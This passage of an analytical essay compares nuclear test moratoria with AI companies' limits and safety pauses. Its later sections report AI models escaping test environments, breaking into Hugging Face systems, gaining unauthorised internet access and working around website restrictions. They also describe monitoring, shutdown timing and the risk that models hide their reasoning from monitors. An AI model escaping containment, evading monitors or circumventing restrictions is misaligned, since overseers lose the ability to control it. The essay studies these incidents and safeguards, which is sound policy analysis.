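The agencies also thought that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. This was reasonable, since American officials were exchanging memoranda about a possible announcement as late as 18 August. The expectation would have made restraint less attractive to Moscow, because the main material penalty for testing was that the Americans would test too, which they seemed likely to do anyway.

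The decision rule fits this case only loosely, because the Soviet Union was hoping for better weapons and more influence over Berlin rather than a final victory. Even so, as in Germany, the disadvantages of restraint were growing, the armed forces were pressing to end it, and the government had kept the means to resume. The theory that leaders gamble to save themselves explains little here, since the estimate contains no evidence that Khrushchev expected to lose power if the pause continued. His public vow did not stop him from ending the pause, though the agencies thought he timed the announcement just before a conference of neutral countries at Belgrade to avoid defying a formal condemnation.

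The moratorium also shows that an escape clause does not reliably predict who will break a promise. The United States had openly reserved the right to resume testing and promised to give notice first, yet it kept to the suspension until the Soviet Union broke it. American presidents also faced pressure to resume, but they resisted it longer than the Soviet leadership did.

President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961. A month later Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another moratorium without controls, according to the U.S. Department of State's *October 1961*. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Burr and Montford (2003) write that pressure for testing on both sides had ended the moratorium and also shaped the treaty. The treaty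 dealt with radioactive fallout but did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, so a government could keep its promise and still test new warheads.

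## Have AI developers kept limits that protest pushed them into?

AI developers have kept some of these limits for years and dropped others. Amazon still bars police departments from using its facial recognition in criminal investigations, six years after it announced a one-year halt. Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons after less than seven years. When companies withdrew a product because of a fault, they usually released a changed version within a year.

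### Which cases count

A case belongs here if people outside a company's management protested against a capability or use that was already on offer or under way, and the company then announced a halt. Employees count as outside management, because their protest mattered most at Google. This rule excludes pauses in training frontier models, as well as limits that a company set from the start without any protest. A few cases below fit it only loosely.

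The cases are not a fair sample of all such promises, because reporters are more likely to cover a reversal than a promise kept. The news agency AFP reported Google's change within a day, but the best evidence that Amazon has kept its halt is a two-sentence clause in its cloud service terms. Other halts that companies have kept are probably missing for the same reason. The cases can therefore help explain why limits last or end, but they cannot be used to estimate how often companies keep them.

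Companies also use the word "pause" for different things. Sometimes a company withdraws a product because of a fault and intends to sell it again, so it breaks no promise if it repairs the fault and resumes. Other times, a company renounces a use indefinitely because it says the use itself is wrong. No repair can justify a return to that use, so lifting the limit is a reversal. The police facial recognition halts were harder to classify because Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for a law that only Congress could pass.

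### Google's promise on weapons

Google supplied the American military with AI to analyse drone footage under the Pentagon's Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens of employees resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it announced principles for its AI work, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

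Google's *AI Principles* lists four kinds of technology that the company would not design or deploy: weapons and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

The petitioners had wanted Google to stay out of the business of war, but this promise did not go that far. Pichai said the company would continue working with the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to an AFP report, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Software like Maven's might also have passed the new test, since Google could have argued that its main purpose was to identify objects in video. The list ended with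 a warning that it "may evolve", so Google kept the right to change its mind, and it named no condition for doing so.

The promise seemed to affect Google's business at first. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the certifications it needed, so the principles may not have been the main reason.

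On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. *Responsible AI*, a blog post by senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, gives several reasons for updating the principles. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had published common standards that companies could follow. Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and the executives believed that democracies should lead and that companies sharing democratic values should help support national security.

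The executives did not mention that the ban on weapons was gone. In its place, they promised that Google would keep its work consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Both ideas were already in the old list, but Google no longer excluded weapons and surveillance as categories and would now judge each project itself.

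Only the argument about democracies bears directly on weapons. If democratic countries need AI to defend themselves, a company that refuses to help may weaken them without making anyone safer. But Google could have made the same argument in 2018. By 2025, its competitors had become more open to military work. OpenAI had deleted its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to American defence agencies that November. Google's management had also become less willing to give way to its staff. In April 2024, it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

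Politics may have contributed too. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), which carries AFP's report, notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Donald Trump's inauguration. Trump had already rescinded his predecessor's order requiring safety practices for AI. The timing is suggestive, but neither the report nor Google's post shows that the government asked for the change. Competition for defence work is the better-supported explanation, because it had been growing for a year before Trump took office.

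Google has since done more military business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and in December it made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for military staff. According to *The end of voluntary pauses*, in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, the Pentagon was reportedly talking to Google and three other developers in February 2026 about tools to find weaknesses in China's power grids and networks. The 2018 promise would have allowed an office assistant for soldiers, but tools for attacking a power grid would have been much harder to reconcile with it, since cutting off electricity can injure people.

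### Police facial recognition

Three companies limited their facial recognition business within four days in June 2020, while Americans were protesting against police violence after an officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in Minnesota. Civil rights groups had criticised the technology for years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union found that Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots (Fortune, 2020). Amazon disputed the finding, but some of its investors had also urged it to stop selling the service to police.

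IBM was the first to act. On 8 June, in a letter to members of Congress about police reform, it announced that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software (IBM, 2020). Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, objected to any use of such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights, including when other companies supplied it. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest step yet by a large technology company. IBM continued to support its existing clients, according to ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

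Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, which it hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Groups that rescued trafficking victims or looked for missing children could continue to use the service. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. Microsoft also said it was not selling to them at the time, so its pledge affected only future sales.

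In May 2021, Amazon extended its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software "until further notice", according to a Reuters report, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The moratorium was due to expire that June, and Amazon could have let it lapse without breaking its word. Congress had passed no meaningful law on the subject (AI Business, 2021), and by September 2026 it had still not passed the general rules the companies were waiting for. That month, lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

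AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its service terms on 11 May 2026, and they still include the moratorium. It covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to find missing people. The terms also set rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency, so AWS apparently still accepts some agencies other than police departments as customers for this use.

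The FBI is the obvious example. After the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. A spokesperson said it was false to suggest that Amazon had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it. The spokesperson added that Rekognition can do many things besides comparing faces.

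Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleged in a lawsuit in Britain that Amazon had sold Rekognition's services to British police despite its promise. Amazon denied this and said it had kept the moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war so that it could use Rekognition. The investigation relied on leaked documents and military sources, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary, *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. If the report is correct, the moratorium probably did not cover this use, because an army is not a police department. An AWS spokesperson responded that the company had no "visibility" into what its customers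 run in its cloud. If Amazon cannot see what customers do with Rekognition, the moratorium depends largely on police departments obeying the terms they accepted.

Microsoft has widened its restrictions. Its access rules for the Azure Face service say that use "by or for U.S. police departments" has been prohibited since 11 June 2020. Its code of conduct for AI services bars facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States but does not mention federal agencies. Biometric Update reports that in 2024 Microsoft also barred police worldwide from using one of its AI services for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, and that it had earlier turned down a California police department that wanted this for body-worn and dashboard cameras. Microsoft's access rules are undated, so they are weaker evidence of its position in late 2026 than Amazon's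 terms are of Amazon's.

IBM's record is more doubtful. It does not appear to have returned to selling general-purpose facial recognition. But in 2023 it took a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the platform was not a general-purpose product and would not be used for mass surveillance. If so, the contract is consistent with the narrow wording of IBM's 2020 letter, but much less so with the letter's broad objections, which led many readers to believe that IBM was leaving the business entirely.

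These halts probably lasted because the companies gave up little by keeping them. Police face matching was a small market for companies of this size, and no government punished them for staying out. Waiting for Congress also spared Amazon and Microsoft from deciding whether the technology had become good enough or whether the protesters had been right. Police could buy facial recognition from specialist suppliers, which probably made the halts easier to keep but also limited what they achieved.

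### Products withdrawn for repair

The four cases in this group are shorter, and most of them ended when the company had changed the product.

On 22 February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people. Users had complained that Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as German soldiers of 1943 who were Black or Asian. No regulator ordered the halt. Google began restoring the feature in late August with a new image model, at first for paying customers, and said the feature would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people.

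Microsoft's Recall takes frequent screenshots of a Windows computer so that the owner can search through past activity. After Microsoft announced it in May 2024, security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored record. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft postponed it. Microsoft then made Recall optional, encrypted the stored data and required users to prove their identity before opening it. It released Recall in April 2025. Britain's data protection regulator had asked questions about the product but had not forced the delay.

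Meta planned to begin training AI in June 2024 on the public posts of adult European users, and the campaign group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the European Union. It began the training on 27 May 2025, after European regulators had agreed on an opinion about the legal questions and a German court had refused to stop it. By then Meta had improved its notices and its objection form, but the practice itself was much the same. The protest won users better information and delayed the training by almost a year, but did not prevent it.

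The limits on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were a response to more serious harm. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image generation there to paying subscribers, which did little for the victims. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The company wrote the limits itself, but under a strong threat of legal action. Reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok in February, so the restriction was also incomplete.

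On the whole, Google and Microsoft dealt with the complaint before they resumed, which is a better test than whether they resumed at all. They still wanted to offer these products, so their return is not evidence that commercial pressure broke a promise.

### The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, do more for it, whereas protesters had asked Google to do less. Anthropic's case does not meet the selection rule, because no protest had forced the company to write its limits into its contracts. The case does show what happens when a government presses a company to abandon a limit.

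Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

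Hegseth's department threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. In the same week, the company dropped a separate promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

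The Pentagon's case was partly about authority. Transformer reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, accused Amodei of wanting "to try to personally control the US Military". On this view, an elected government is accountable for how it uses force within the law, and a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful order. Hegseth also argued that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation.

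Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The disagreement is largely about whether existing law is an adequate limit. If it is, Anthropic's restrictions only obstruct the people entitled to decide. But if AI allows lawful uses that the law never anticipated, such as assembling scattered personal data into a record of everyone's life, then a promise to obey the law still permits the uses that worried Anthropic most.

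The Pentagon could have addressed its reliability concern by buying from another supplier. The wider penalties are harder to justify on those grounds. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two supply chain designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

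On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rested on a different law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it was reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to stress the damage in a lawsuit, but losing defence customers and the trust of their suppliers was plainly expensive. Anthropic had still not removed the limits, and said it was considering whether to ask the full court to review the decision.

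Other developers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. During the dispute, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had the same red lines as Anthropic, but he preferred to negotiate and soon reached an agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Transformer, argued that Anthropic was exposed only because it had done the work needed to serve the government on classified matters. A developer that wanted to avoid such a threat might therefore avoid classified work entirely or accept it without conditions.

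### What decided the outcomes

The wording of these promises was a poor guide to how long they lasted. Amazon promised a one-year halt and has so far kept it for more than six, while Google wrote that it "will not" build weapons and then deleted the sentence. How much each company had to give up explains the difference better. Google faced growing demand for military AI and competitors willing to meet it, whereas Amazon gave up a small line of business that few people in government were asking it to resume. The convictions of a company's leaders also matter, since Anthropic has given up far more for its limits than Google was visibly giving up for its promise in 2025. Anthropic's leaders chose their limits themselves, while Google's accepted theirs under pressure from employees who later lost much of their influence.

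The table leaves out Anthropic because no protest produced its limits.

| Company and protest | Halt | Duration | Outcome | Main cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: employees oppose Project Maven | Open-ended renunciation of AI for weapons | June 2018 to February 2025 | Reversed | Demand for military AI, rivals' defence work and weaker staff pressure |
| Amazon: civil rights groups and investors oppose police use of Rekognition | One-year moratorium, later indefinite | Since June 2020 | Kept in its narrow form, though critics dispute this | Low cost and no federal law |
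| Microsoft: the same protests | No sales to American police until a law exists | Since June 2020 | Apparently kept and widened | Low cost and no federal law |
| IBM: the same protests | End of general-purpose facial recognition | Since June 2020 | Kept in its wording, but IBM took British face-matching work in 2023 | Narrow wording |
| Google: users object to Gemini's images of people | Halt until fixed | February to August 2024 | Resumed with changes | New model and tighter limits |
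| Microsoft: security researchers criticise Recall | Halt until fixed | June 2024 to April 2025 | Released with changes | Better security and user consent |
| Meta: noyb opposes training on European posts | Pause requested by the Irish regulator | June 2024 to May 2025 | Went ahead with modest changes | Clearer legal position |
| xAI: public anger over sexualised images | Limits on editing pictures of real people | From January 2026 | Incomplete in the first weeks | Threat of legal action, but weak enforcement |

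## Have AI laboratories' safety pauses survived competition?

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice in 2026 despite competition, but neither pause lasted more than about two weeks. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop developing its models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026, before competition had really tested it, because it expected its rivals would not stop.

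A pause commitment like Anthropic's is a promise to stop if a stated condition arises, whereas OpenAI's pauses halted work already under way. A company may never have to act on such a promise, and it can also pause without having made one.

### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first such safety policy from a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

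In the policy, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections a model would need at each level. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, would need tighter security and filtering than one that could not. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. It called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

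The 2023 version said Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless the actor was stopped, in a case where AI could help stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have met this description.

The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate the risk. This was a true escape clause, because the other developer only had to be less careful than Anthropic, not malicious. From then on the pause commitment depended on what competitors did, but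 many people still treated it as binding and, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic failed to correct them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Anthropic removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

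Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So it withdrew the promise before any rival had overtaken it during a pause, because it expected that keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage. The change took effect on the day the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over military contracts, but that dispute concerned other limits, and in the policy Anthropic gives competition as the reason.

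The argument assumes that rivals would carry on, which is plausible, and that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, even if it has to accept more risk to stay there. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing the second assumption, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The argument is much weaker against a short pause than a long one, since a rival can gain only a few weeks from a pause of a few weeks. What a pause might achieve politically also counts for little in the argument. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to deal with the problem of competition.

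Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy created bad incentives. Reaching a threshold could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit that a model had reached it. Decisions about thresholds involve judgement, and the company's own employees made them. Any pause commitment that a developer enforces on itself has this weakness. Dropping the pause reduces the incentive to understate danger, but it also means that a finding of serious danger no longer obliges the company to stop.

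### What remained

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including programs that screen for dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass these filters, and measures against theft of the model. It promised to maintain this level of protection whatever its competitors did. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant further risks. In these reports it must explain why it decided to go ahead despite the risks. A separate "roadmap" lists safety goals, but Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments".

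Stronger protections, including a security standard meant to stop even a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will work towards these recommendations but cannot promise to follow them on its own. It has promised to follow them if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable.

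Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to maintain a high level of protection by default and could lower it if a rival did less. The new policy sets a lower default, which Anthropic must raise only if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer has to use the stronger safeguards when nobody knows how careful its rivals are. That will probably be the usual situation, since developers know little about each other's internal security.

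Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, repeats the company's reasons almost word for word, including the admission that the feared situation has not arisen. Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Before February, the first of two such thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised to make a written case at that point that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The July version sets the threshold at models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automation. This threshold is much higher, so the duties attached to it will begin later.

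### Was it a broken promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had made its commitment look more binding than it was, and some said they had lost trust in its other promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, calls the pause an "implied" commitment and its removal the biggest change in the new version. Others say the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

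The 2023 wording supports the critics, because it excused Anthropic from pausing only in an extreme emergency. Their case was weaker by February 2026, because the broader escape clause had been public for sixteen months and Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. Anthropic apparently never refused a pause that the policy required, so in that narrow sense it withdrew its promise without breaking it. But a pause commitment is useful mainly because it binds a company when pausing would harm it. Anthropic gave up this one because it expected such harm, so the critics have good reason to discount any similar promise it makes.

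Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they later came to view it more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the promise, they argue, it would either have fallen behind when it had to pause or have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but they also admit that they were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, which reflects poorly on the old policy.

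They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, with outside review compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They add that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

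### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

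The framework also contains an escape clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

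| Policy | Conduct by rivals that matters | Effect on the company's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is likely to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen them |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent protections | May lower them, but must press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower them, but must stay above the rival's level |
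| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals follow the industry-wide recommendations | Must raise them |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause because OpenAI has to stay safer than the rival, though that standard is low if the rival is very careless. Both companies reserved the right to judge their rivals' conduct themselves. In the summer of 2026, when one of its models seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold, OpenAI slowed down instead of using its clause, although its main competitor said a pause was unnecessary.

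### How many times did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards the company now uses from training to release. The company developed many of them during and after a series of halts that began in July. Two of the halts were general pauses in training, and the others were narrower.

| What OpenAI halted | When | Trigger | How work resumed |
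|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Reported 20 July | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Limited access, with new monitoring |
| Use of frontier models in research systems with certain tools | July | A breach at Hugging Face | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The same breach and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
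| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | The same | To follow more evidence of alignment |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | September to 1 October | A research model gained unauthorised internet access | Training without internet access |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards good results. Alignment means a model behaves as its developer intends and accepts human oversight. Astra was OpenAI's next major model. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

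OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first and smallest halt, which involved a model that could work on difficult problems for a long time. This also gave the model more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI turned the failures it saw into new tests and gave users more control before letting some staff use the model again.

Later in the summer, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into systems at Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. This probably also interrupted some training, since reinforcement learning requires running the model. OpenAI then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume.

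### The pause announced in August

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Eleven days later it announced a two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The post gives no dates for the pause but describes it in the past tense, so the pause had apparently ended by then. Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its work on safety.

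OpenAI separated risky work in its research systems more strictly from the internet and from its other networks, and began testing those boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models used tools. The strictest rules applied to the Astra model, and much of the work on it was still paused on 18 August because that work did not yet meet them.

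The new monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were to pause the activity. This is a very small pause commitment, with the advantage that nobody needs to weigh the competition before acting. But the system relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and that reasoning does not always show the model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make concealment less likely.

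OpenAI said that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The pause ended after two weeks, but the monitoring continues indefinitely, so it may well become the larger expense.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. By then OpenAI was describing the safeguards for Astra's release. The summer's measures had delayed the model, but OpenAI had not abandoned it.

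This is also some evidence against Anthropic's point about bad incentives. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical before it was sure, even though the finding meant extra cost and delay. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and a company with no public incident to explain might find it easier to decide that a model was still just below the Critical threshold.

### The second pause

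The new safeguards failed within about a month. On 20 September an internal research model gained limited internet access during a training run that was supposed to be offline. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff did not stop the run manually until about two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The August rule allowed staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the run went on far longer than OpenAI had intended. The reported cause was technical, and there is no sign that anyone kept the run going for commercial reasons.

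OpenAI then extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to running them with tools. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further with simulated attacks. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its earlier argument for safety had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. It planned to start a new run with better alignment training, which meant discarding some work it had already paid for.

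During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration. It resumed training three days later, so its own documents probably did not yet meet the standard.

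Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models restarted on 1 October, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The wider pause therefore lasted at most eleven days, and somewhat less if it began only after the first investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

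The main change was to run frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also used its strongest models to look for ways through the new barriers. By November, it had a system that automatically stopped a job if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that another mechanism could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures directly address the September failure and go well beyond what OpenAI had in August.

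They did not remove every weakness. In the week that OpenAI explained how it had resumed, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Their access was valuable because without it, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for when it had stopped, what it had fixed and whether it was ready to restart.

### Pressure from outside

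No regulator or court appears to have ordered either training pause, but OpenAI was under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of all the leading developers after models escaped their safeguards during tests. The breach at Hugging Face led to a Senate investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic were also going through a voluntary federal review and preparing to sell shares to the public.

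Pressure also came from inside OpenAI. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff had recently left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that without a pause, more researchers would have left. This may have mattered a great deal, since a developer that loses its researchers also falls behind its competitors. Competition for staff can therefore favour a pause for a short time, even while competition for customers discourages one.

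Such pressure probably made it easier for OpenAI to stop, but the timing suggests that the incidents mattered most. OpenAI halted some work immediately after the July breach and stopped the September run on the day of the incident. Public scrutiny may better explain why it announced the pauses and described the repairs in such detail.

Commercial pressure worked against pausing. Four days before OpenAI announced its first training pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI thus stopped some training without assurance that its closest rival would do the same. Later in the year, OpenAI said that its decision to pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org. OpenAI has an interest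 in stressing this loss and has not published a figure for it.

Slowing down together also carried a legal risk. After Altman supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development, the companies faced an antitrust lawsuit that TechSpot attributes partly to this support. A company that pauses alone avoids that accusation but loses ground to competitors that continue.

### Anthropic's halt in October

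Anthropic announced a narrower halt on 9 October 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

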